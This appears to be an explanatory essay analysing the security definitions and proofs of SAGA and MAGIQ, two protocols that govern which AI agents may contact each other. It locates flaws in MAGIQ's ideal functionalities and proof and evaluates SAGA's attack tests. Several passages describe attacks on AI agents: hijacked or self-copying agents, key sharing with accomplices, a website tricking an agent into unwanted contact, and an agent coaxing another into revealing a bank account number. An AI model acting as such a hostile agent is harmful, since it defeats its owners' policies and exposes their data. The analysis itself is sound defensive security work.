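Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight attacks and showed that those eight fail. To show that every attack fails, designers first need an exact definition of what an attacker must not be able to do. Avizheh's team wrote one for MAGIQ using universal composability (UC), a framework that Ran Canetti introduced in *Universally Composable Security* (2001). In a later tutorial, *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* (2006), Canetti explains that a definition can miss a feasible attack, or be so strict that it rejects protocols no feasible attack would break.

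### The real protocol and the ideal one

Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents could leave contact authorisation to a perfectly trusted party. It would keep the registry, the contact policies and the counters, and answer each request for contact correctly. No attacker could take it over or change its records, so it would need no keys or signatures. This imagined party is called the ideal functionality, F. It is written as a short program with a memory, and its instructions define security. A real protocol is secure if using it is as good as using F.

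Canetti makes "as good as" precise by comparing two worlds. In the real world, the agents run the protocol over a network, and a program called the adversary controls the network and all corrupted agents. In the ideal world, the honest agents only pass their inputs to F and return its outputs. The attacker in the ideal world, called the simulator, can do only what F's instructions permit, such as submitting requests in a corrupted agent's name.

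A third program, the environment, tries to determine which world it is running in. It represents everything outside the protocol, including the users and any other software they run. It chooses the honest parties' inputs, sees their outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout. At the end it outputs 1 or 0 as its guess.

The protocol "UC-realises" F if, for every adversary, there is a simulator such that, for every environment, this difference is negligible:

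| Pr[environment outputs 1 in the real world] − Pr[environment outputs 1 in the ideal world] |

Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as the key length n grows.

Suppose Mallory could open a session with Bob's agent without permission. An environment could direct the attack and output 1 whenever Bob's agent accepted the session. It would often output 1 in the real world but never in the ideal world, where F refuses the session. A proof that no environment can tell the two worlds apart therefore rules out any such attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet, provided the attack uses only powers that the model gives the adversary.

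Most of the work in such a proof is building the simulator. In MAGIQ, a corrupted agent that requests contact expects a record signed by the Provider, but F does not produce signatures. The simulator of Avizheh and colleagues therefore generates key pairs for the Provider and the certificate authority and signs a record that passes all the agent's checks. It can submit the agent's request to F and send the record only if F allows the request. If a program that has only F's answer can produce a convincing reply, the real reply cannot help an attacker do anything that F does not permit.

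### Why the guarantee holds when protocols run together

A protocol can be secure on its own but fail when another runs beside it. Suppose two sealed-bid auctions run at once. Alice encrypts her bid in one, and Mallory, who cannot read it, submits a copy in the other. When Alice reveals her bid and the key, Mallory copies those too. Mallory has matched a bid she did not know when she submitted hers, even though the encryption worked. She could not do this in an ideal auction, where each bidder must tell the trusted party an actual amount.

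Earlier definitions could miss such attacks because the environment supplied inputs before the protocol started and collected outputs after it finished. In Canetti's framework, the environment and the adversary can exchange information after every message, so the environment can carry Alice's encrypted bid from one auction to the other while both are running. The simulator has to respond as this exchange happens, and it cannot restart the environment to try a different answer, a common technique in older proofs.

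The universal composition theorem then lets designers build large systems from small parts. If a scheduling service uses F to decide who may contact whom, and a protocol π UC-realises F, the service can use π instead with essentially the same effect.

Suppose the scheduling service uses F once and some environment could detect that π had replaced it. Combining that environment with the rest of the service would give a larger environment that distinguishes π from F, which contradicts the assumption that π UC-realises F. If the service uses F many times, one can replace the uses one by one. If each replacement changes the environment's output probability by at most a negligible ε, a thousand replacements change it by at most 1,000ε, which is still negligible.

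The basic theorem assumes that the separate uses do not share secrets or records. Canetti and others later extended it to cover protocols that do, such as those that share a signing key. The basic theorem's assumption matters for MAGIQ because its functionalities share several lists.

### What the registration functionality stores and reveals

MAGIQ divides its definition among several functionalities. The registration functionality, F_Reg, accepts three commands from users.

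| Command | What F_Reg checks | What it stores | What the adversary learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register a user | The Provider is on an approved list and the user has no account | User, Provider and password | The user and the Provider |
| Register an agent | The password is correct and the agent is not yet registered | User, agent and the agent's "attribute" | The user and the agent |
| Set a contact policy | The password is correct and the agent is registered | The policy | That this user contacted the Provider |

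The last column limits what the real protocol can reveal. F_Reg does not reveal which agents Bob's policy admits, so if an eavesdropper on MAGIQ's network could work this out, the simulator could not reproduce it and the proof would fail. F_Reg does reveal the names of registered agents.

Although F_Reg is a trusted party, it stores a new user or agent only after the adversary replies "ok", because the adversary controls the network. A real attacker can block Alice's registration message, so no protocol could meet a definition in which registration always succeeded.

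As printed, the command for setting a policy has no such pause. F_Reg notifies the adversary and immediately updates the policy. Suppose Bob blocks Alice's agent while an attacker delays Bob's message to the Provider. In the real protocol, Alice's agent can still obtain permission, but in the ideal world the block has already taken effect. An environment could use this difference to tell the two worlds apart. The simplest repair is to wait for "ok" here too, though the definition would then allow a network attacker to delay a block.

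The policies in F_Reg are also simpler than the ones users write. Each entry contains a direction, one agent's name and a budget, with no asterisks. The definition therefore doesn't cover how the Provider chooses between overlapping patterns, so the Provider could resolve a tie in a way Bob didn't expect without violating it.

### The authorisation functionality line by line

The authorisation functionality, F_A-auth, has the registered agents and their contact policies, as well as a counter for each pair of agents. When Alice's agent asks for permission to contact Bob's, F_A-auth follows these steps:

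1. It checks that both agents are registered.
2. It looks up both contact policies and checks that each allows the pair.
3. It finds the pair's counter. On the first request, the counter starts at B, the smaller of the two users' contact budgets.
4. It checks that the counter is at most B.
5. It lowers the counter by one.
6. It sends "Allowed", with the names and attributes of both agents, to Alice's agent, the Provider and the adversary.
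7. It adds the same "Allowed" entry to a list of permissions.

Step 2 captures MAGIQ's rule that both users must consent. It also rules out the attack in which Mallory's agent uses a permission that Alice's agent obtained, because the entry in step 7 names Alice's agent as the holder.

In step 6, F_A-auth reveals to the adversary which agent obtained permission to contact which. MAGIQ encrypts requests to the Provider, so an eavesdropper might not learn this in practice, but the security definition does not require the protocol to hide it. If a competitor found out which suppliers a company's agents were approaching, that would not violate the definition.

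F_A-auth has no instruction for a refusal, so it sends nothing, whereas MAGIQ's Provider replies with a failure message. A complete definition would need a "Refused" answer and would have to specify whether that answer is the same when the agent does not exist as when the policy protects it.

### A test that never fails

Step 4 contains a mistake. The counter starts at B and only goes down, so it is always at most B. Suppose Alice's and Bob's policies both set a budget of two contacts. MAGIQ's protocol checks instead that the counter is above zero:

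| Request | Counter in protocol | Protocol's answer | Counter in F_A-auth | F_A-auth's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Allowed, since 2 > 0 | 2 | Allowed, since 2 ≤ 2 |
| 2 | 1 | Allowed, since 1 > 0 | 1 | Allowed, since 1 ≤ 2 |
| 3 | 0 | Refused | 0 | Allowed, since 0 ≤ 2 |
| 4 | 0 | Refused | −1 | Allowed, since −1 ≤ 2 |

MAGIQ's discovery protocol enforces the budget, but F_A-auth, the ideal functionality that defines its security, does not. An environment can therefore distinguish the real world from the ideal one by having Alice's agent ask three times and outputting 1 if the third answer is a refusal, which is certain in the real world and impossible in the ideal one. No simulator can hide the difference, because F_A-auth sends "Allowed" directly to Alice's honest agent. Taken literally, the claim that the protocol UC-realises F_A-auth is false.

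The obvious fix is to replace "counter ≤ B" with "counter > 0". F_A-auth would then refuse the third request, as the protocol does. The test may have been copied by accident from the session functionality, where the counter goes up and is checked against an upper limit.

The mistake matters even though the protocol is right, because people use definitions to judge other designs. A Provider that ignored contact budgets would match the printed functionality more closely than MAGIQ's own Provider does.

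Interpreting B as the current budget would not help. Suppose Alice's agent has 12 contacts left and Bob lowers his budget to 2. The agent would fail the test, since 12 is more than 2, and the counter would stay at 12. But if Bob left his budget unchanged, the agent could keep making contact for ever.

Even with the corrected test, the definition does not let Bob renew a budget. F_A-auth sets the counter only on the first request, and changing the policy through F_Reg doesn't affect it, so once the counter reached zero, it would stay there whatever budget Bob set. Avizheh and colleagues clearly intend renewal to work, since they state that Bob can assign a new budget at any time. The definition would need a renewal command that specifies what happens to the old counter.

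### From permission to authorisation soundness

Avizheh and colleagues name five security properties for MAGIQ:

- **Confidentiality:** only the two agents in a session can read its messages.
- **Authentication:** each party verifies the identity of the other, both when it connects and within the application.
- **Message integrity:** nobody can alter, forge, replay or reorder messages.
- **Accountability:** anyone can verify which agent sent a message and which user owns that agent.
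- **Authorisation soundness:** agents interact only if their owners have authorised it, and they stay within the budgets for sessions, messages and time.

F_A-auth cannot provide authorisation soundness on its own, because it issues permissions but does not control what agents do without them. If F_A-auth refused Mallory's agent permission to contact Bob's agent, Mallory's agent could still send Bob's agent a message.

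The session functionality, F_Ases, controls the conversation. When Alice's agent has a task, F_Ases runs the agent's code to determine which agent to contact and what to ask. It applies the smaller of the two message budgets and the shorter of the two time limits. Before it processes each request, it checks that the permission list has an entry for the two agents and that neither limit has been reached. It then runs the code of Bob's agent to get a reply.

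F_Ases cannot provide authorisation soundness alone either, because it does not control who is added to the permission list. If anyone could add an entry, F_Ases would let Mallory's agent through. The two together provide soundness because F_A-auth adds an entry only when both users' policies allow the contact, and F_Ases lets agents talk only if they have an entry.

This combination depends on F_Ases reading the same list that F_A-auth writes. The printed definitions use the same name for both lists but have no step that passes entries from one functionality to the other. F_A-auth also labels entries "Allowed", while F_Ases looks for "AuthorizationAllowed", so an exact implementation could not start any session. Since Canetti's basic theorem does not cover shared records, the cleanest solution would be a single functionality that handles registration, permission and sessions.

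Avizheh and colleagues' ideal functionality, F_Ases, runs the agents' own code, which is unusual. They designed it this way because an eavesdropper can count encrypted messages without reading them. If Alice's task takes five exchanges, the simulator has to fake five, but it isn't given the task. F_Ases therefore carries out the task and gives the simulator each message's length and timing. If an attacker controls one of the agents, F_Ases also reveals both users' budgets, which the agents exchange when they open a session.

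### Where the session definition differs from the protocol

One command in F_Ases lets an adversary who has corrupted an agent replace the message budget that its owner set, which undermines MAGIQ's main protection against a hijacked agent. Suppose Alice allows her agent 3 messages and Bob allows 100. An attacker who controls Alice's agent could raise her limit to a million. F_Ases would then take the smaller of the two limits, so the agent could send 100 messages instead of 3.

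The protocol is stricter than F_Ases, because Bob's agent accepts only a limit that Alice's software has signed. But a proof based on F_Ases does not guarantee that Alice's limit holds when her agent is corrupted, which is when she most needs it. F_Ases should let the adversary change only a corrupted agent's time limit, since such an agent can ignore its own clock in the real protocol.

F_Ases also counts requests and replies together, whereas the protocol counts each agent's messages separately. If both users set a limit of three, the protocol allows three messages from each agent. With a counter that starts at zero, F_Ases allows two requests and two replies, then stops at the third request. A task that needs three exchanges would therefore succeed in the real world and fail in the ideal one. Separate counters for each agent would fix this.

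Accountability is also weaker in F_Ases than in the list of properties. When a corrupted agent breaks the rules and the session stops, F_Ases identifies the agent responsible. But it has no command that lets an outsider check who sent a particular message. If Mallory's agent asks an innocent agent to help write attack code, and the request is correctly formed and within budget, the session continues and F_Ases identifies nobody.

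The protocol does not clearly fill this gap. The agents protect most messages with a tag computed from a session key that both hold. Bob's agent can tell that a message came from Mallory's agent because it did not write the message itself, but it cannot prove this to the police, since it could have computed the same tag. To meet the stated property, F_Ases would need a command to verify a message's author, and the protocol would probably need a signature or similar evidence for every message that might matter later.

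### Permissions that never run out

F_A-auth adds entries to the permission list, but neither it nor F_Ases removes them. F_Ases accepts an entry from any earlier session if the entry names the right two agents, so a single permission lasts for ever.

Suppose Bob gives Alice's agent a contact budget of 1 and a message budget of 10 per session. With the corrected counter, F_A-auth would grant one permission and refuse the next request. But Alice's agent could use its one permission to open a new session every day. After a year it could have sent 3,650 messages, although Bob meant to allow one contact.

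The protocol guards against this by including a nonce in each permission, so Bob's agent can recognise and refuse a permission it has already accepted. The definition doesn't require this check, so the proof could not reveal that a version of MAGIQ lacked the nonce. This matters in practice because the printed formulas are inconsistent about whether the Provider's signature covers the nonce.

The definition does not capture withdrawal either. If Bob removes Alice's agent from his policy, F_A-auth refuses its later requests, but the old entry stays on the permission list. F_Ases does not check the contact policy, so Alice's agent can keep opening new sessions indefinitely. The real protocol also lets an agent use a saved permission after a block, and a proof based on this definition cannot reveal the problem because the ideal world permits the same thing.

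*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) makes freshness part of the request. In its formal model, an agent's request contains a nonce and a timestamp or period of validity, along with the agent's identity, the action, the resource and the circumstances. A request to F_A-auth, by contrast, mainly names the two agents. The 2026 model covers one agent dealing with one gateway, so it would need a second owner's policy to apply to Alice and Bob.

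MAGIQ's definition could gain freshness and withdrawal through a few changes:

- F_A-auth would give each permission a unique number and an expiry time.
- When an agent opened a session, F_Ases would check that the permission had not expired and that both policies still allowed the contact.
- F_Ases would then delete the permission, so that the agent could not use it again.

MAGIQ as it stands would not meet this stronger definition, because the Provider's signature has no expiry date and Bob's agent does not check whether the policies have changed. The protocol would need both an expiry date and such a check before anyone could prove it secure under this definition.

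The stronger definition would also need realistic time limits for blocking and withdrawing permission. It could require Bob's block to take effect at the next session, because his software can tell his agent directly. When Alice withdraws permission from her hijacked agent, it would be more practical to allow a fixed delay, such as five minutes if her agent has to show a recent statement from the Provider. The designers could then prove that a permission never works beyond that delay after it is withdrawn.

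### Earlier definitions for OAuth

Researchers had already defined secure authorisation for OAuth, the web standard for letting one application act in another. For example, Alice might let a printing website fetch photos from her online album. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, defined three properties instead of an ideal functionality:

- **Authorisation:** an attacker cannot get at Alice's photos through the permission she gave the printing website.
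- **Authentication:** an attacker cannot log in to a website as Alice. This matters because many websites also use OAuth for logging in.
- **Session integrity:** a website gains access to Alice's data, or logs her in, only if she asked it to, and it uses the account she chose.

These guarantees depend on the relevant parties being honest. If an attacker controls the album itself, for instance, no protocol can protect the photos.

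While trying to prove the properties, Fett and colleagues found four attacks. Two broke both authorisation and authentication, and the other two broke session integrity. In one attack on authorisation, Mallory misleads the printing website about which service Alice chose, so the website sends a secret from the album to Mallory's server. To fix this, they proposed that the service name itself in its reply. A MAGIQ permission that did not name its holder would have a similar fault, because it would also be a valid credential that doesn't show where it belongs. With fixes for all four attacks, they proved that OAuth has the three properties in their model of the web.

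MAGIQ has no equivalent of session integrity. Its definition requires Alice's policy to allow her agent to contact Bob's, but doesn't require Alice to have wanted this particular contact. In F_Ases, the task comes from the agent, although the accompanying text describes the user as providing it. If a malicious website tricks Alice's agent into contacting Bob's, the session is authorised as long as both policies allow it. A property like session integrity would require evidence that the task came from Alice. This is harder to define for agents than for websites, because a person clicks a button to start an OAuth login, while an agent may choose its own contacts hours after receiving a general instruction.

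Chari, Jutla and Roy (2011) had earlier applied Canetti's method in *Universally Composable Security Analysis of OAuth v2.0*. They wrote an ideal functionality for giving a third party access to a user's web data, where the user logs in with a password. They then built a protocol that UC-realises it, assuming secure connections like those TLS provides, and adapted it to run in an ordinary browser. The result matched one of the modes in the draft OAuth 2.0 standard, except that meeting the formal definition also required the third party, such as the printing website, to support secure connections, a condition the draft had left out.

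*Modular Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0 in the Three-Party Setting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) also divides the problem into parts, because OAuth's complexity and flexibility make it hard to analyse as a whole.

A list of properties is easier for outsiders to check than an ideal functionality. Most readers can judge whether "an attacker cannot log in as Alice" is what they want, but they would find the fault in F_A-auth only by following the counter through several requests. However, a list protects only against the problems its writers thought to include. An ideal functionality describes everything the system should do, so it also covers consequences that nobody listed, and the composition theorem lets designers reuse the result in larger systems.

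Designers of contact authorisation could write an ideal functionality and then prove short statements about it, such as "with a budget of two, the third request fails" and "one permission opens at most one session". Checking these two statements would have shown that MAGIQ's printed definition satisfies neither, before anyone started on the protocol's security proof.

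## What has been proved and tested about these systems?

The evidence for MAGIQ is a security theorem that its designers argue by hand, while the evidence for SAGA is eight attack tests and an automated analysis of its messages.

### MAGIQ's theorem and what it assumes

Avizheh and colleagues state that MAGIQ UC-realises F_Reg, F_A-auth, F_Ases and a fourth ideal functionality, F_Cses, for a task in which one agent coordinates several others. They work in a "hybrid" model, in which the protocol can call on perfect versions of certain outside services. The theorem therefore holds only if those services and MAGIQ's cryptography behave as follows:

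| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Secure channels | TLS authenticates both ends, hides the content of messages and prevents changes to them |
| Certificate authority | A public record holds the first key that each party registers |
| Trusted clock | Everyone reads the same time, and no attacker can change it |
| Unforgeable signatures | An attacker who has obtained signatures on any messages it likes still cannot sign a new one |
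| Ideal hash functions | Each new input gets a completely random output, and the same input always gets the same output |

These assumptions are common in cryptography, but some of them leave gaps when applied to MAGIQ. The definition of a secure channel comes from a 2008 analysis of TLS, and Avizheh and colleagues assume that the newer, quantum-resistant TLS also meets it. The idealised certificate authority never changes or revokes an entry, so the theorem does not cover cases where Bob loses his laptop and needs new certificates.

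The most awkward assumption is the ideal hash function, known as a random oracle. No real hash function is random, but cryptographers accept proofs that assume one as good evidence of security against attacks that do not exploit a particular function's inner workings. MAGIQ is meant to resist attackers with quantum computers, who could run a hash function on a superposition of many inputs at once. The oracle in MAGIQ's proof accepts only one ordinary input at a time, and the simulator relies on a record of those inputs. Cryptographers have a separate model for quantum access to hash functions, but the printed proof does not use it. The claim of quantum resistance therefore rests more on MAGIQ's choice of components than on its theorem.

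### The discovery proof in two cases

To prove that discovery is secure, Avizheh and colleagues have to build a simulator that imitates the exchange with the Provider using only what F_A-auth reveals. The Provider is honest throughout, but the agent asking for contact may be honest or corrupted.

Suppose Alice's agent is honest. TLS hides its exchange with the Provider, so the environment sees only what the agent outputs at the end. When F_A-auth outputs "Allowed", the simulator makes up a record for Bob's agent, with an endpoint, certificates and signatures from Bob. It signs the record with a key it generated for the Provider, then gives the record and the signature to Alice's agent.

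That last step breaks the rules of the model. Avizheh and colleagues explain that an honest agent in the ideal world passes on exactly what the functionality sends, and F_A-auth sends only "Allowed" with the two agents' names and attributes. In the proof, the real agent outputs a record and a signature, so the environment could tell the two worlds apart from the form of the answer. An easy fix is for the real agent to output only "Allowed" and keep the record internal.

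If Alice's agent is corrupted, the attacker reads everything the agent receives, so the simulator's made-up record has to be convincing in detail. The simulator waits for the agent to send the two identifiers and stops if either agent is unregistered. Otherwise, it builds a signed record as before, and all the signatures pass verification.

The environment might still distinguish the simulation by its endpoint. It supplies Bob's inputs, so it can know the address at which he registered his agent and notice if the simulator uses a random one. F_A-auth passes on an "attribute" for each agent. If the definition stated that this attribute includes the endpoint, the simulator could use it.

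The simulator also has to determine whether Bob's policy allows the contact. In Avizheh and colleagues' proof sketch, it checks the request against an authorisation table. But F_Reg keeps contact policies secret, and in the detailed proof the simulator stores an empty policy for each agent, so it has no policy to check the request against. The simulator should instead submit the request to F_A-auth and release the record only if the answer is "Allowed". The detailed proof does not spell out this step, even though only this step connects the proof to Bob's policy.

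### A mistake in the proof of the message budget

The session proof covers the cases where both agents are honest, where the initiating agent is corrupted, and where the receiving agent is corrupted. When Alice's agent is corrupted, the simulator acts as Bob's agent and must reject any message that lacks the next value in Alice's hash chain.

Suppose Alice's agent has revealed s₂ and should now reveal s₁, the value that hashes to s₂. It sends a random value x instead. In the real protocol, Bob's agent hashes x, gets something other than s₂ and rejects the message.

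On receiving x, the printed simulator instead programs the random oracle to output s₂, and continues unless the oracle refuses. The model allows this programming, which means choosing the output for an input that nobody has tried yet. Nobody has hashed x before, so the oracle accepts and the simulator lets the false value through. An environment could use this to tell the two worlds apart. The simulator should hash x and compare the result with s₂, which is roughly what the shorter proof sketch describes.

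The mistake in the proof does not help an attacker, because in the actual protocol Bob's agent does make the check. But the printed proof does not establish the message budget, which is MAGIQ's main addition to SAGA.

### Attacks and situations outside the proof

Avizheh and colleagues assume "static" corruption, in which the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that an attacker takes over partway through a task, perhaps after it visits a malicious website. Such attacks are harder to simulate because, at the moment of takeover, the simulator would have to produce a complete memory for the agent, with keys and random values that fit every message the agent had already sent.

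The theorem also gives no protection against a dishonest Provider, and it does not limit what an honest-but-curious one may learn.

The proof also assumes that users are honest. It therefore doesn't cover Mallory, who owns her agents and signs whatever limits she likes for them, unlike the honest owner of a corrupted agent. Bob's own limits should still restrain her, but showing this would require a proof in which the attacker controls a user's signing key.

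MAGIQ's guarantees do not cover the agents' budgets if both agents in a session are corrupted. Attacks that only flood the network are also out of scope.

For tasks with several agents, the proof covers three cases: every agent is honest, only the coordinating agent is corrupted, or all the receiving agents are. If Alice's agent arranges a dinner with the agents of Bob, Carol and Dave, and only Carol's is corrupted, none of these cases applies. The universal composition theorem may well fill this gap, because each of the three conversations is a separate session, but someone still has to write out the argument. The proof also covers only one hop, so it does not apply if Bob's agent consults other agents before replying. For agents that choose their contacts as they go, Avizheh and colleagues leave the complete proof to a full version of the paper.

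Avizheh and colleagues also leave modelling and proving forward security for future work, although they state that MAGIQ provides it. A protocol has forward security if an attacker who steals an agent's long-term keys today cannot use them to read conversations recorded last month. MAGIQ probably has this property, because its session keys come from random numbers that the agents exchange inside a TLS connection, and modern TLS protects each connection with temporary keys that both ends then delete.

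### The missing steps between the two worlds

Describing a simulator is only part of a proof in this framework. The designers must also show that no environment can distinguish its output from the real protocol. They usually do so through a series of "games", each slightly different from the one before, that lead from the real world to the ideal one. For discovery, the series might be:

- Game 0 is the real protocol.
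- Game 1 is the same, but stops if anyone presents a signature that its supposed signer never made.
- Game 2 replaces the real keys and records with simulated ones.
- Game 3 takes its decisions from F_A-auth and is the ideal world.

If pᵢ is the probability that the environment outputs 1 in game i, then:

|p₀ − p₃| ≤ |p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − p₂| + |p₂ − p₃|

The designers have to show that each term on the right is negligible. The first term is negligible because the two games differ only if somebody forges a signature. The last term is negligible only if F_A-auth gives the same answers as the real Provider. The proof would fail at this step because the printed F_A-auth keeps allowing contact after the budget has run out.

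Avizheh and colleagues defer these games to the full version for all four functionalities. Their printed proof is closer to a detailed plan than to a finished proof. The errors look repairable, but until somebody repairs them and writes out the games, the theorem is weaker evidence than the phrase "provable security" in the paper's title suggests.

### SAGA's eight attack tests

Syros and colleagues built eight hostile agents to attack their own software. Most of the tests represent agents that an attacker has registered or honest agents that an attacker has taken over. Some also represent agents that copy themselves or share their keys with an accomplice.

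| What the hostile agent does | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Connects without valid TLS credentials | The connection fails | Connecting to the receiving agent |
| Connects without a one-time key or token | The receiving agent ends the session | Asking for a token |
| Presents another agent's registration confirmation | The Provider's signature does not match the attacker's details | Asking for a token |
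| Uses a token that has expired or run out | The receiving agent closes the connection | Sending a request |
| Uses a token issued to another agent | The token contains the other agent's key, so the receiving agent rejects it | Sending a request |
| Asks to contact an agent whose policy excludes it | The Provider refuses to give it a one-time key | Discovery |
| Tries to register copies of itself | It fails the check that a user is human | Opening a user account |
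| Uses its own valid token | The receiving agent accepts it until the token expires or runs out | Sending a request |

SAGA blocks seven of these attacks completely. Each of the seven breaks a rule that the protocol explicitly checks, so the tests mainly confirm that the software performs those checks. This is useful because programmers do forget checks, but it provides little evidence about attacks the designers did not think of.

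Some of the results also follow from the assumptions. Syros and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot get past the human check, and then find that an agent that cannot pass it cannot register. A more demanding test would have a capable agent try to get past a real identity service.

In the test with another agent's token, the attacker has the token but not its rightful holder's keys. SAGA's threat model also allows an agent to share its keys. If Alice's agent gave an accomplice both its token and its keys, Bob's agent would accept the accomplice. The damage would be limited because Bob's agent counts the requests made with each token, so Alice's agent and the accomplice would share the same ten requests.

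None of the eight tests covers a Sybil attack in which one person registers several agents through a real user account.

The attack with a valid token succeeds for a time because its requests follow the rules and look the same to Bob's agent as legitimate ones. The attacker may have hijacked Alice's agent after it obtained the token, or may own an agent that Bob's policy allows. If the token allows ten requests, the attacker can make all ten, even if Bob removes the agent from his policy before they are used up. In their conference slides, Syros and colleagues count this among eight attacks "successfully mitigated". That is fair if mitigation means limiting how long an attack lasts, but the test does not measure how much harm the attacker can do in that time.

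### What automated tools proved about SAGA

In their NDSS 2026 paper, Syros and colleagues also modelled SAGA in ProVerif and Verifpal, two programs that analyse security protocols. They report proofs that agent registration is authenticated and that communication between agents is authenticated and secret. The attacker in their model can intercept any message and construct new ones, but cannot break the cryptography.

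Both tools use the symbolic model, in which, as Dax explains in *Advancing Security Protocol Verification* (2025), abstract terms stand for strings of bits. An encrypted message is simply the term enc(m, k), and a rule states what somebody with the key can do with it:

dec(enc(m, k), k) = m

An attacker who has both enc(m, k) and k can apply the rule to obtain m. Without k, the attacker can store, copy or forward the term but can learn nothing about m. Similar rules describe signatures and the Diffie–Hellman method.

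To check secrecy, the tool looks for any sequence of steps by which the attacker could obtain the message. Authentication becomes a statement about the order of events, such as:

accepted(Bob's agent, Alice's agent, m) ⇒ sent(Alice's agent, Bob's agent, m)

This means that whenever Bob's agent accepts m as a message from Alice's agent, Alice's agent must have sent m to Bob's agent earlier. ProVerif searches for a case in which Bob's agent accepts m without Alice's agent having sent it to Bob's agent. It can prove such statements for any number of simultaneous sessions, which no set of tests could do.

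### Symbolic and composable proofs compared

| | Symbolic verification (SAGA) | Composable proof (MAGIQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Unbreakable, according to fixed rules | Breakable with negligible probability |
| Definition of security | A list of properties | An ideal functionality |
| Who checks the reasoning | A computer program | People |
| Other protocols running alongside | Covered only if the model includes them | Covered by the composition theorem |

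The symbolic approach protects better against mistakes in reasoning. ProVerif works through every case its method requires, whereas a person can write "similar to above" and miss a step, as seems to have happened in MAGIQ's discovery proof. Neither approach protects against a poor choice of definition, and a program can prove a property other than the one users need.

The drawback of the symbolic model is that the attacker can use only the operations in its rules. With some real signature schemes, for instance, an attacker can create a new public key that also verifies somebody else's signature. A tool will not find an attack that depends on this unless the researchers have added a rule for it. MAGIQ's assumption that signatures are unforgeable does not rule this out either, because the attacker has not signed anything new.

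Composition matters for SAGA because Syros and colleagues designed it to work with A2A. They send A2A messages through SAGA's protected connections and protect Agent Cards with signatures. A proof about SAGA alone does not automatically cover this combination. For example, if an agent used the same key for both protocols, a signature made for one might be valid in the other. Researchers could model the two together and run the tools again, but they would have to repeat this for each new combination. A finished composable proof would avoid that work.

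### Does SAGA lack a proof that it enforces policies?

Avizheh and colleagues object that SAGA has no security model for enforcing policies. The three properties support this objection, because all three can hold even when a user's policy is violated. Suppose Bob's policy excludes Mallory's agent, but a fault in the Provider's software gives that agent a one-time key anyway. Mallory's agent then gets a token and starts a conversation with Bob's agent. The conversation is still authenticated and secret, because each agent has correctly identified the other and nobody else can read their messages.

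Syros, Suri and colleagues write in the conference paper's abstract that their token mechanism offers "fine-grained control" over an agent's interactions and provides "formal security guarantees". The evidence for the control is the design and the attack tests, not a proof, though readers could easily take the abstract to mean that the control itself has been proved. Only one of the attack tests involves an agent that a contact policy excludes.

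This is not a limitation of symbolic tools, which could check a statement about permission:

issued token(Bob's agent, X, key) ⇒ gave key(Provider, X, key)

One property to check is that Bob's agent issues a token to agent X only if the Provider gave the one-time key for that token to X. The April 2025 protocol lacks this property, because an agent can pass an unused key to another registered agent. This property is not one of the three that Syros and colleagues report. A tool given it to check should find the attack within a few steps.

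ProVerif is not well suited to counters, so checking budgets would need a different kind of tool. A model checker such as TLC can explore every possible state of a small system. Two agents and a budget of two contacts produce only a handful of states, so TLC would immediately show whether a third request succeeds. Running it on F_A-auth would have exposed the faulty budget test.

Avizheh and colleagues are therefore right about what SAGA lacks, and their attempt to define policy enforcement is an advance. But their definition does not require the contact budget to be enforced, and their proof is unfinished. Neither system yet has a sound, complete proof that agents can make contact only as their owners' policies allow.

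### Who has checked the work?

Much of the analysis comes from the same small group. Laws and colleagues examine how SAGA fares under a dishonest Provider, a much harsher test than the original eight. However, two of those colleagues, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, also co-wrote SAGA and MAGIQ. Researchers who know a system well are often good at finding its faults, but they may also share its assumptions. Outsiders could start their own analysis with SAGA's public code, which Avizheh and colleagues used for their performance comparison.

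Related work in 2026 mostly addresses other parts of the problem. Avizheh and colleagues describe AITH, a quantum-resistant delegation protocol that Zhaoliang Chen published in April. The user's "standing instructions" set cryptographically backed limits for the agent, and the system checks each action against them in under a microsecond instead of requiring a new signature every time. This could help Alice control her own agent, but proof that the agent follows her instructions would not show that Bob had agreed to hear from it.

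Avizheh and colleagues also cite a comparison by Zeynab Anbiaee and others of four protocols, including A2A and the Agent Network Protocol. It identifies risks from the protocols' designs, such as two agents having the same name and tokens coming to permit more than they should. SAGA and MAGIQ prevent duplicate names, but overly permissive tokens remain a risk in SAGA because its tokens do not specify what an agent may ask for.

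## What happens if the provider itself is dishonest?

A Provider can become dishonest without its owners intending it. SAGA's Provider might run on rented cloud machines, where an insider, or an attacker who has taken over another customer's program, could gain control of part of the Provider. Laws and colleagues examined this case in May 2026 by attacking a working copy of SAGA from inside the Provider, and they describe 16 successful attacks.

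### Three components and six kinds of harm

Laws and colleagues divide the Provider into three components, any of which an attacker might control. The protocol manager handles requests from users and agents. The access control engine decides whether a contact policy allows a request. The database stores the accounts, policies, counters and one-time keys.

The attacks fall into six categories of harm, and each breaks at least one of three standard security properties. Availability means people can use the service when they are entitled to, integrity means its records and decisions are correct, and confidentiality means private data stays private.

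| Harm | Example | Property broken | Components that can cause it | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a user out | The Provider confirms Bob's registration but stores nothing | Availability | Protocol manager, database | 2 |
| Untraceable users | The Provider admits Mallory without checking her identity | Integrity | Protocol manager | 1 |
| Leaked personal data | The Provider copies Bob's email address and password | Confidentiality | Protocol manager, database | 2 |
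| Ignored instructions | Bob revokes his agent and gets a confirmation, but the agent stays active | Availability, integrity | Protocol manager, database | 2 |
| Forbidden contact | Mallory's agent gets permission although Bob's policy excludes it | Integrity | All three | 4 |
| Blocked contact | The Provider refuses Alice's agent although Bob's policy allows it | Availability | All three | 5 |

Some damage can outlast the attack. SAGA allows each person one account, so a corrupted registration could keep Bob out even after the operator restores an honest Provider. If the Provider has admitted people without checking them, the operator may have to verify every user again. No repair can undo a password leak, which is possible because the protocol manager sees the password in full before the Provider stores its hash.

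The harms can also combine. If the Provider admits Mallory without checking her identity and then lets her agent contact Bob's against his policy, nobody can trace what her agent does next. Laws and colleagues give a sample conversation in which a malicious agent, pretending to prepare an expense report, gets Bob's agent to disclose his bank account number.

### What users' signatures protect

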